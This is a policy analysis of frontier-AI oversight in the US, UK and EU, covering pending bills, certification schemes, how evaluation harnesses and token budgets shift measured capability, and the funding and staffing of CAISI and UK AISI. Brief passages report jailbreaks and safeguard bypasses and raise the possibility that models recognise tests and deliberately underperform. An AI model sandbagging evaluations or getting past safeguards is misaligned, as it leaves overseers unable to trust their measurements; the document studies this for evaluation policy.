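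Obernolte and other House Republicans hope to pass a bill before then, while they still have a majority, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). It is unclear which bill they mean, because the one Vedomosti describes would give CAISI $100 million a year, which doesn't match the FRONTIER Act.

Trahan has moved in another direction. On 19 November, she published an outline of a rewrite that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still to come. Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a competing bipartisan safety bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan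 AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Representative Ted Lieu wants the outgoing Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as they stand, Homeland Security could order shutdowns, but Commerce's emergency orders would be the exclusive route for dealing with much the same danger.

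Other Democrats would keep more of the work in government. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to have a federal charter and high-risk systems to be proven safe in government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers enforceable standards from NIST and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

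Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but most bills need 60 votes there and the president can veto them. State experience also points towards a modest law. *CSIS's Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules, reports that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while those close to existing industry practice passed.

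### The European division of labour

The EU has already put a mixed system into law. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

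The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with support from the AI Office and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code is an interim measure until European standards bodies produce formal technical standards. A developer that followed those standards would be legally presumed to have met the duties they cover.

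Legal authority stays with the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model for this, including the source code. If an evaluation gives serious cause for concern, the Commission can require fixes under Article 93, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

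| System | Who writes the criteria | Who tests | Who decides on release | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and auditors | The developer at first; later, the model must pass | Not specified |
| Thomas's self-regulatory body | The body, with the supervisor's approval | The body's examiners and the supervisor | The model must pass; the developer can appeal | The body for lighter penalties; the supervisor for suspensions and large fines |
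| FRONTIER Act | Commerce sets minimum requirements; verifiers propose methods | Licensed verifiers hired by the developer | The developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | Commerce in emergencies; federal and participating state attorneys general for fines |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security writes rules on shutdown | No routine testing | The developer, until Homeland Security orders a slowdown or shutdown | Homeland Security |
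| EU AI Act | Lawmakers set duties; the code and later standards add detail | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | The developer, unless the Commission restricts or withdraws the model | The Commission |

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Because the supervisor chooses the private tester, the tester has no reason to please the developer. The FRONTIER Act could do the same by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers, as Anthropic's framework suggests an agency might do. Europe's system is less suited to emergencies. After a finding like Amazon's, the AI Office could demand information, send in experts and then seek restrictions, but Articles 91 to 93 set no deadlines for urgent cases.

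## Can certification cover tools, users and setting?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra earned two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The perfect score also cost less, at about $4,100 instead of $24,200. A certificate based on either run would be accurate, but someone who saw only one of the results could badly misjudge the model.

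If a model's abilities stay roughly the same across different tools, users and settings, a certifier can test it once and publish the result. If they change a lot, the certifier has to test many configurations or find something else to certify.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap, using an earlier version of the model. The standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories so that they fit in its working memory. With these additions, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and its score on the "low" reasoning setting rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

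ARC Prize, which runs the test, decided to publish both results because the standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A government worried about misuse should care more about the adapted result, since attackers will use whatever setup works.

The choice of harness can also change which model scores higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two extra settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. That rule is sensible for a contest, but a certifier of dangerous capabilities would need to allow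 custom harnesses too, because someone planning an attack could build one for that purpose.

### How much difference a harness makes

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that among similarly capable models doing long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart on the standard harness.

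Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers a cleaned-up version of the same test, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

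The studies disagree partly because they compared different sets of models. The models in the Harbor study differed widely in ability, so the harness accounts for less of the variation in their results, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. The harness's effect also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models. The score was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, although the lower figure is very uncertain.

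Small tests can exaggerate the harness's effect on scores. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), researchers changed only the harness, and GPT-4o's score changed by 4 tasks out of 15. But scores varied randomly by about 2 tasks between runs, so some of the difference was probably due to chance.

These results fit together reasonably well if swapping one competent harness for another usually changes little, while a harness that lacks something the model needs, such as memory, can hide most of the model's ability. A certifier can't know in advance which kind of harness it has, so it has to try several. It should also record the cost of using each one, which would matter to an attacker with little money. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 solved about as many tasks with each harness, but needed twice as many tokens (the small units of text that models read and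 write) per solved task with one as with another.

### The effect of a bigger budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. For their cyber data, they gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text, and up to 100 million on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Models made five attempts at each task and learned whether they had succeeded, but got no hints.

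The token budget made a large difference. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results as time horizons. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. For the best models, the cyber time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a certifier who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

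Extra computing doesn't help with every task. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. UK AISI thinks gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and hacking is one of those areas.

A larger token budget may also help very little if the harness is poor. To use tens of millions of tokens, a model needs a harness that summarises its earlier work, much like the adapted harness for ARC-AGI-3.

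Testing at several token budgets is affordable, at least for exercises like these. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550, so a certifier could test a dozen harnesses for less than $50,000. Skilled staff and realistic tasks would probably cost much more than the computing.

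A budget limit could also be a safeguard. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on an offensive security benchmark and a defensive one. With larger budgets, the agents attacked more successfully but did not defend meaningfully better. If this holds more widely, a developer could hinder attackers more than defenders by capping the tokens available to unvetted customers. But two benchmarks are limited evidence, and an attacker could spread the work over several accounts.

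The setting is harder to reproduce in a test. UK AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones, partly because they lack some security features. Hurel notes for RUSI that developers admit many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task. A certifier can therefore overestimate a model's abilities by testing it on easy targets and underestimate them by giving it too little computing power, possibly in the same test.

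### Nine cases from one model

An invented example shows what this means for access decisions. A developer has one new model that is very good at finding software flaws. It offers the model in three harnesses:

- a chat window with no tools;
- a scanner that reads a customer's code and lists the flaws, without showing the model's raw output;
- an autonomous agent that can run commands on a network for days.

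Three groups want access: members of the public, a hospital's security staff, and a firm that tests other companies' defences. A reasonable decision-maker might settle the nine cases like this:

| | Public | Hospital security staff | Testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Allow, with strict filters | Allow, with looser filters for defensive questions | Allow, with looser filters for defensive questions |
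| Code scanner | Allow for code the user can prove they own | Allow | Allow with the code owner's permission |
| Autonomous agent | Refuse | Allow on a copy of the hospital's network | Allow on live systems with the target's written consent and full logs |

The decision-maker can learn a lot about the differences between the rows from tests. A certifier could run the model in each harness and measure how many flaws it finds and how many it can exploit. The differences between the columns depend on identity, skill, intentions and consent, which no test of the model can measure. Kembery and colleagues suggested comparing how much expert and inexperienced users get out of a model, which would help account for skill. A certificate for the user's own security, such as the one Anthropic accepts from some applicants, provides a little evidence that the user is trustworthy.

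Separate certificates would handle the hospital's autonomous agent badly. The model could pass its tests, the harness could work as intended and the staff could be trustworthy, but a scan might still crash a monitor that a patient depends on. The danger comes from the combination, and recognising it requires some knowledge of hospitals.

A certifier wouldn't always need nine separate assessments. If the autonomous agent were harmless even when used by an anonymous attacker, misuse would not be a serious concern in the other eight cases. This shortcut works for weak models but not for the ones governments want to restrict, because those are dangerous in the worst case. Covering three token budgets and two levels of safeguards as well would raise the number of assessments from nine to 54.

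### What a clean test proves

Suppose a certifier tries 100 times to get past the safeguards in one of these configurations and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.03. So the certifier can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%.

A 3% success rate isn't reassuring when users can easily try again after failing. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. When every test attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so the certifier would need about 3,000 failed attempts, with no successes, to lower it to 0.1%.

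Even this calculation overstates what the certifier knows about determined users, because it assumes that their attempts resemble the certifier's. An attacker learns from each failure, concentrates on whatever nearly worked, and may have a better harness or more time. A method that the certifier's 100 attempts were very unlikely to include might work every time once someone finds it and posts it online. Outside testers had spent a long time on Fable 5 before Amazon found its bypass.

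A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly with the new models. Mowshowitz worried that the models might be deliberately underperforming, though this was more a general concern than a reaction to these scores. It seems at least as likely that the models are a bit worse at those tasks. Repeating the same test wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model that hides an ability would hide it in the repeat tests as well.

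Clean tests are still useful. A hundred failed attempts to get past a product's safeguards are good evidence that ordinary users won't do so by accident, and such tests rule out the worst products. But they are weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would also fail.

### When a rule is worth writing

Someone therefore has to decide how much of this variation to settle in advance. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, analysed the general problem in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A legislature can ban driving above 55 miles per hour, or it can ban driving at an excessive speed and let courts decide what that means. Kaplow calls the second option a "standard", in the lawyer's sense. For AI, that would mean judging case by case, while a technical standard with a pass mark is much closer to the speed limit.

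Kaplow argues that fixed rules and case-by-case judgement differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. A fixed rule takes more work to write because its drafters have to study the problem beforehand, while case-by-case judgement takes more work to use because each judge has to study the problem again and each driver has to guess what the law requires. Rules therefore tend to be better for situations that are common and similar, and judgement for those that are rare or varied.

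Access decisions differ from speeding in that a developer can ask for a decision before it releases a model, so uncertainty delays the developer more than it exposes it to punishment. But Kaplow's comparison still applies. Let *F* be the cost of writing the rule, *J* the cost of judging a case individually, *R* the cost of applying the rule to a case, and *E* the average cost per case of the extra mistakes that the rule causes by ignoring details. The rule is worth writing if it will be used in more than *F* / (*J* − *R* − *E*) decisions before it becomes outdated.

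All the costs in this table are invented:

| Rule | *F* | *J* | *R* | *E* | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of new frontier models | $3 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | 30 |
| Vetting of organisations for an existing tier | $600,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 40 |
| Quarterly update of the release rule | $500,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | 5 |

If the release rule lasted six months and about five frontier developers each launched two major models in that time, the rule would apply to ten decisions, saving $1 million but costing $3 million. The vetting rule needs more decisions to pay for itself, but it would easily reach that number, since the government had approved roughly 100 organisations for Mythos 5 within about six weeks.

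Regular updates make the release rule a better investment. With ten decisions a quarter, each update would save $500,000 more than it cost, and the rule would repay its original cost in five quarters. With five decisions a quarter, each update would save only as much as it cost.

A threshold written into a yearly technical standard could be badly out of date for much of the time it is in force. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. At the faster rate, the horizon would be about 1.6 times as long after three months and nearly six times as long after a year.

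The most important number is probably *E*, the cost per decision of the mistakes the rule makes beyond those individual judgement would make. If *E* is $160,000 or more, the denominator is zero or negative, and no number of decisions makes the rule worthwhile. Nobody can estimate *E* with much confidence for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. Supporters of a standing authority are in effect assuming that *E* is large, while supporters of certification think they can make it small by choosing better things to certify.

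### What certifiers could do about it

Certification could start with the product that people use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model with several harnesses to learn about the model itself, but treating the harness as part of what is measured when judging a deployed system. Certifying the model and harness together would work well for the code scanner in the invented example, because the developer controls its tools, memory and budget. But a customer with direct access to the model could write a new harness after certification. The certificate would then have to cover a range of harnesses up to some limit on tools and tokens, and the developer would have to enforce that limit.

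Certifiers could also examine how a developer tests, an approach that the Council on Foreign Relations article and Ball both favour, in different ways. A technical standard could require developers to raise the token budget until the model stops solving new tasks, try more than one harness, and publish the settings with the scores. UK AISI is working on something similar, a "minimum informative budget" for each test. Such requirements would go out of date slowly because they don't mention any particular model or score. But a developer could meet them all and still find that its model is dangerous, and the certificate would not settle whether to release it.

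Then there are retesting triggers, which make a certificate lapse or shrink when something important changes. The evidence above suggests a workable list:

| Change | Why the old result may mislead | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, even under the same name | The model may have new abilities | Capability and safeguard tests |
| New tools, better memory or a larger budget | The harness may have been hiding abilities | Capability tests in the new harness |
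| Retrained or looser safeguards | Old bypasses may work again | Attempts to get past the safeguards |
| A new group of users or a new setting | Skills, intentions and possible damage differ | Checks on users and on the setting |
| A working bypass or a case of misuse | The earlier tests missed something | A quick check of that specific finding |
| A large fall in the price of computing | More people can afford the bigger budgets | Capability tests at those budgets |

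The first trigger matters because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. In May 2026, UK AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also gave to its partners. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had completed it in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Chance could easily explain that difference in so few attempts, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before.

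Safeguards can also weaken between versions. OpenAI adjusted how GPT-6.2 refuses high-risk requests after noticing that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well. A certificate carried over from the previous version would not have shown this decline.

Triggers reduce the need for judgement but don't remove it. Someone still has to decide whether a new tool is significant, and developers have an interest in calling it minor. A certifier could instead set a measurable threshold, for example by counting as significant any harness that raises the success rate on a fixed set of tasks by more than five percentage points. Developers could run that check automatically with every update, at little expense, but it would miss abilities that the tasks don't cover.

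Quarterly renewal, as in Hassabis's plan, would catch gradual changes that no single trigger would. Monitoring after release would add evidence about real users, whom tests represent poorly. A developer can look for suspicious use of a model it hosts and tell the certifier what it finds, but it sees almost nothing of how people use a model they have downloaded. Monitoring also detects misuse only after it has begun, which may be soon enough for a fraud but not for an attack on a power grid.

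### Authorising a use

A more radical reply is to stop certifying models altogether. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that permission should instead be given for using a model in a particular field, with a named organisation responsible for that use. They write mainly about medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice, and mainly oppose delaying the use of AI in those fields until researchers can explain how it works inside. They point out that society lets surgeons operate without understanding how their brains work because it has exams, supervision, liability and ways to take a licence away.

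Their other main argument is that AI's abilities are uneven. They cite a field experiment in which AI made consultants better at many tasks, but consultants who used it on one complex management problem were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. A certificate of the AI's general competence would have misled those consultants about that problem.

Konrad and colleagues would authorise a use only if it met six conditions:

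1. Most real use falls within the approved field.
2. Somebody can check the outputs, by formal proof, by observation or through an institution.
3. Someone monitors the system for failures after release.
4. A named organisation is accountable.
5. People affected can get reasons and appeal.
6. The rules state in advance what would lead to restriction or withdrawal, and who decides.

A use that fails any one condition gets no authorisation. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 62 had documents describing a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release. Under their rule, most of the others would presumably fail the third condition and be refused authorisation.

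The scheme suits the hospital's code scanner very well. The field is clear, a named hospital is responsible, staff can check each reported flaw, and the developer can end access. The autonomous agent's authorisation could cover a copy of the network and exclude the live one.

Certification for a specific use suits public chatbots badly, because people use them for everything. Konrad and colleagues reply that a general-purpose model doesn't need general permission, and that each organisation that builds it into important work should seek its own. That makes sense for a bank or a clinic, but an anonymous attacker won't register as the responsible organisation, and the developer that sells the chatbot can't name one field of use. For downloadable models, they similarly argue that the duty passes to whoever builds them into a service, but this also leaves out people who don't intend to obey the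 law.

So authorisation by use mainly protects people from careless organisations. In June the US government was worried about hostile users, and protection against them still depends mainly on the safeguards and the general release decision. The scheme also leaves room for discretion. Meeting all six conditions allows an institution to consider the use but doesn't oblige it to approve, and someone must judge whether there is enough evidence that each condition is met.

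### Routine decisions and hard ones

Some access decisions could become routine fairly soon. The best candidate is vetting organisations for an existing access tier, because many similar organisations apply. Applicants could also see from published criteria how to qualify. Products with a fixed, narrow harness and updates that stay within measured limits are also good candidates.

Other decisions will keep needing judgement. A clearly more capable model brings abilities that existing tests may not cover, and only a handful of such models appear each year. Opening an autonomous harness to anonymous users is a similar case. A newly discovered bypass usually needs a decision within days, on incomplete evidence, though an agreed severity scale would reduce disagreement. Publishing a model's weights needs judgement because nobody can reverse it. Kembery and Reed advise particular caution there,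 and suggest that when evidence is unclear, a developer could first offer the model through a closely monitored service to learn how people use it.

Decisions can move from the second group to the first. Kaplow observed that once a court has applied an open-ended norm to a situation, the ruling can serve as a rule for similar cases later. If an authority has approved ten hospital scanners on much the same terms, it can publish the terms and let certifiers handle the eleventh, but this only works if it publishes its reasons too. This is a more modest version of the argument that an authority is valuable for what it learns from past cases, and it means that the terms certifiers apply come from the authority's earlier judgements.

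### Would an agency measure any better?

A government body would probably not do much better. UK AISI has skilled staff and early access to models, yet it underestimated them for a while. It had estimated the pace of progress with 2.5 million tokens per task. When it allowed 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. To its credit, UK AISI found the problem and published the correction itself, but it did the early work on larger budgets jointly with Irregular, a private security company, so being public or private seems to have made little difference.

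An agency could use its access to classified intelligence to choose realistic harnesses and budgets. It could also change its methods as soon as it found a flaw, while a certifier might have to wait for a new edition of the standard. But like a certifier, it would face the 3% limit after 100 clean trials, models that recognise tests, and a shortage of realistic targets.

An agency and a certifier differ more in what they can do after the measurement. For the hospital's autonomous agent, both could have the same test scores, with the same gaps, and both could ask the hospital what would happen if its patient monitors went down for ten minutes. Based on the answer, the agency could refuse access or allow it only at certain hours. The certifier could do so only if somebody had already written a requirement that covered that situation.

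## Can government build and keep expertise?

An agency can use its discretion well only if its staff understand the models and stay long enough to learn from earlier cases. The United States and Britain have both had government testing bodies since 2023. Neither body has regulatory power, but the British one has built a much stronger public record.

### Money, staff and access

Figures for CAISI's funding range from $10 million to $30 million because they count different things:

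| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | That appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| $30 million | Three annual appropriations of $10 million, without the loan |

The first figure appears in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more money. The second, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes a loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports $10 million in each of three fiscal years, which fits Rasser's count of about $30 million since 2024. With the loan, the total would be $40 million.

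Comparisons with Britain vary for the same reason. UK AISI's parent department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that (DSIT, 2025). At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is eight times CAISI's appropriation, while £66 million is about six times CAISI's funding with the loan included. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). That is half of what it had planned to spend on the institute in the four years to 2030.

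| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with at least five developers | Voluntary; one developer reportedly withheld a model in 2026 |
| Publication | Stopped in June 2026 | Regular reports and separate studies |
| Place in government | Part of NIST, with senior staff moving towards the White House | Part of the science department, with a direct line to the prime minister |

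CAISI has done a lot with a small staff. By May 2026 it had completed 40-odd evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. It could test in classified settings, and a task force brought in specialists from other agencies. It has published two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

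UK AISI's access also depends on developers' goodwill. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The British government replied that Anthropic and the institute were still working together, and that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The problem doesn't seem to have lasted, since UK AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its launch in November. But neither government could have forced a developer to hand over a model.

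### What UK AISI has found

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. The credits are fairly good evidence of UK AISI's skill, because a company has little reason to credit an outsider with finding flaws in its product unless the outsider found them. The lack of credits is weaker evidence against CAISI, which may have given its findings to developers privately or classified them.

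UK AISI's repeated tests are more relevant to whether a public body can learn from case to case. Its first trends report drew on two years of these tests, and DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the results in December 2025. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

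In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A new team would struggle to measure such changes, because it would have no earlier results of its own and developers may have retired the older closed models.

The institute also has the attention of senior politicians. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was already the prime minister's AI adviser. In September she also became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had significant limitations. Burnham cited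 the letter before a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and had the institute publish it.

This is influence over policy, not over a release. UK AISI's tests did not delay the launch of Fable 5.

### CAISI's bad year

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026 and was reportedly out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was due to fill in (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

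In May, the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. The agreements seem to have survived, since Rasser listed them in July. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected that outside researchers and businesses relied on this work, and in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Five months later, CAISI still hadn't resumed publishing its reviews, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

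CAISI had relevant knowledge when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reports that CAISI staff seem to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. But cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders had far more say than CAISI in what happened. CAISI's later assessment of Anthropic's new safeguards may have had more influence.

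By October, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that an official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right about the prominence, since the White House largely ignored CAISI when the ties were weaker. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a finding reflected the tests or what the president's staff wanted to hear.

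Giving the work to other agencies might not keep the expertise in government either. The June order made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for the classified cyber test. The NSA has deep technical knowledge, but CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center.

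### Why officials become experts

Sean Gailmard and John Patty, two American political scientists, analysed when officials have a reason to become experts in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, a legislature wants good policy but doesn't know all the facts that determine how a policy will turn out. An official can learn those facts, but learning takes effort and the knowledge has little value in other jobs. "Slackers" care only about their pay and how hard they work. "Zealots" also care about the policy. The argument then goes like this:

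1. Slackers don't invest in expertise, because better policy brings them no benefit.
2. Zealots invest only if they expect enough discretion to act on what they learn.
3. They must also expect to keep their jobs long enough for the effort to pay off.
4. The legislature therefore gets experts only if it gives discretion to people with strong views of their own, who will sometimes use it in ways the legislature dislikes.

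A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why advisory power and short tours of duty together discourage evaluators from learning the job. Suppose that learning the job takes an evaluator 12 weeks of extra effort. The evaluator works on five decisions a year and considers improving one of them worth two weeks of effort. If the evaluator's findings always settle the decision, the benefit matches the effort after 12 / (5 × 2) = 1.2 years. If decision-makers follow the findings only one time in five, that takes six years. An evaluator on a two-year tour therefore has good reason to learn the job in the first case but not in the second.

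The model also creates a problem for OpenAI's blueprint, which would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise. If officials become experts because they expect authority, Congress may have to promise the authority first. It might be enough for the law to set a firm date for compulsory evaluations, with a check on CAISI's readiness shortly before.

UK AISI seems to be a counterexample, since it has become expert without any power to decide. One reason may be that the model assumes expertise gained in government is of little use in other jobs, which isn't true of much AI testing. Someone who learns to break AI safeguards while working in government can use that skill at a developer or a private evaluator. The assumption fits other knowledge better, such as how to use classified intelligence in a test or why officials decided an earlier case as they did. A standing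 authority is supposed to be especially good at accumulating this kind of knowledge.

UK AISI's staff also have rewards other than formal authority. They can publish, developers fix some of the flaws they find, and the prime minister reads their warnings. CAISI's staff were ordered in June to stop publishing, and they had little sign that the president read their warnings. The order may have given them less reason to stay, as well as depriving outsiders of information.

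The model's last step applies to AI too, because people who take a pay cut to test dangerous AI systems probably worry about them more than most voters do. A legislature that wants their expertise has to accept some of that caution or limit it by requiring them to publish their reasons and letting courts review their decisions.

### What Congress could buy

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year, but the section creating the centre would expire after five years.

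To address what went wrong in 2026, the bill would require the White House to include CAISI's director in meetings between agencies on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director could also decide whether to publish an evaluation, but information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it.

Testing would remain voluntary, however, and CAISI would have no regulatory power. The bill would also bar any government from using information a developer gave CAISI when regulating that developer's related activities. This ban should make companies more willing to cooperate, but if read broadly, it would stop the Commerce Department from relying on a bad test result when it restricts a model. The people with the best evidence would then have even less influence on access decisions.

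The bill's $20 million for CAISI is modest. The administration asked for more, proposing to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would shrink NIST, CAISI's parent organisation, by cutting funding for its laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called the $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right amount.

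Based on the tasks the administration has given CAISI, the Institute for Progress estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The largest item in the second budget is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Running evaluations and monitoring the field would take another $13.7 million. These sums are far less than a mistake about a frontier model could cost, but they cover only a testing and advisory body. A standing authority would also need lawyers, investigators and people to conduct hearings.

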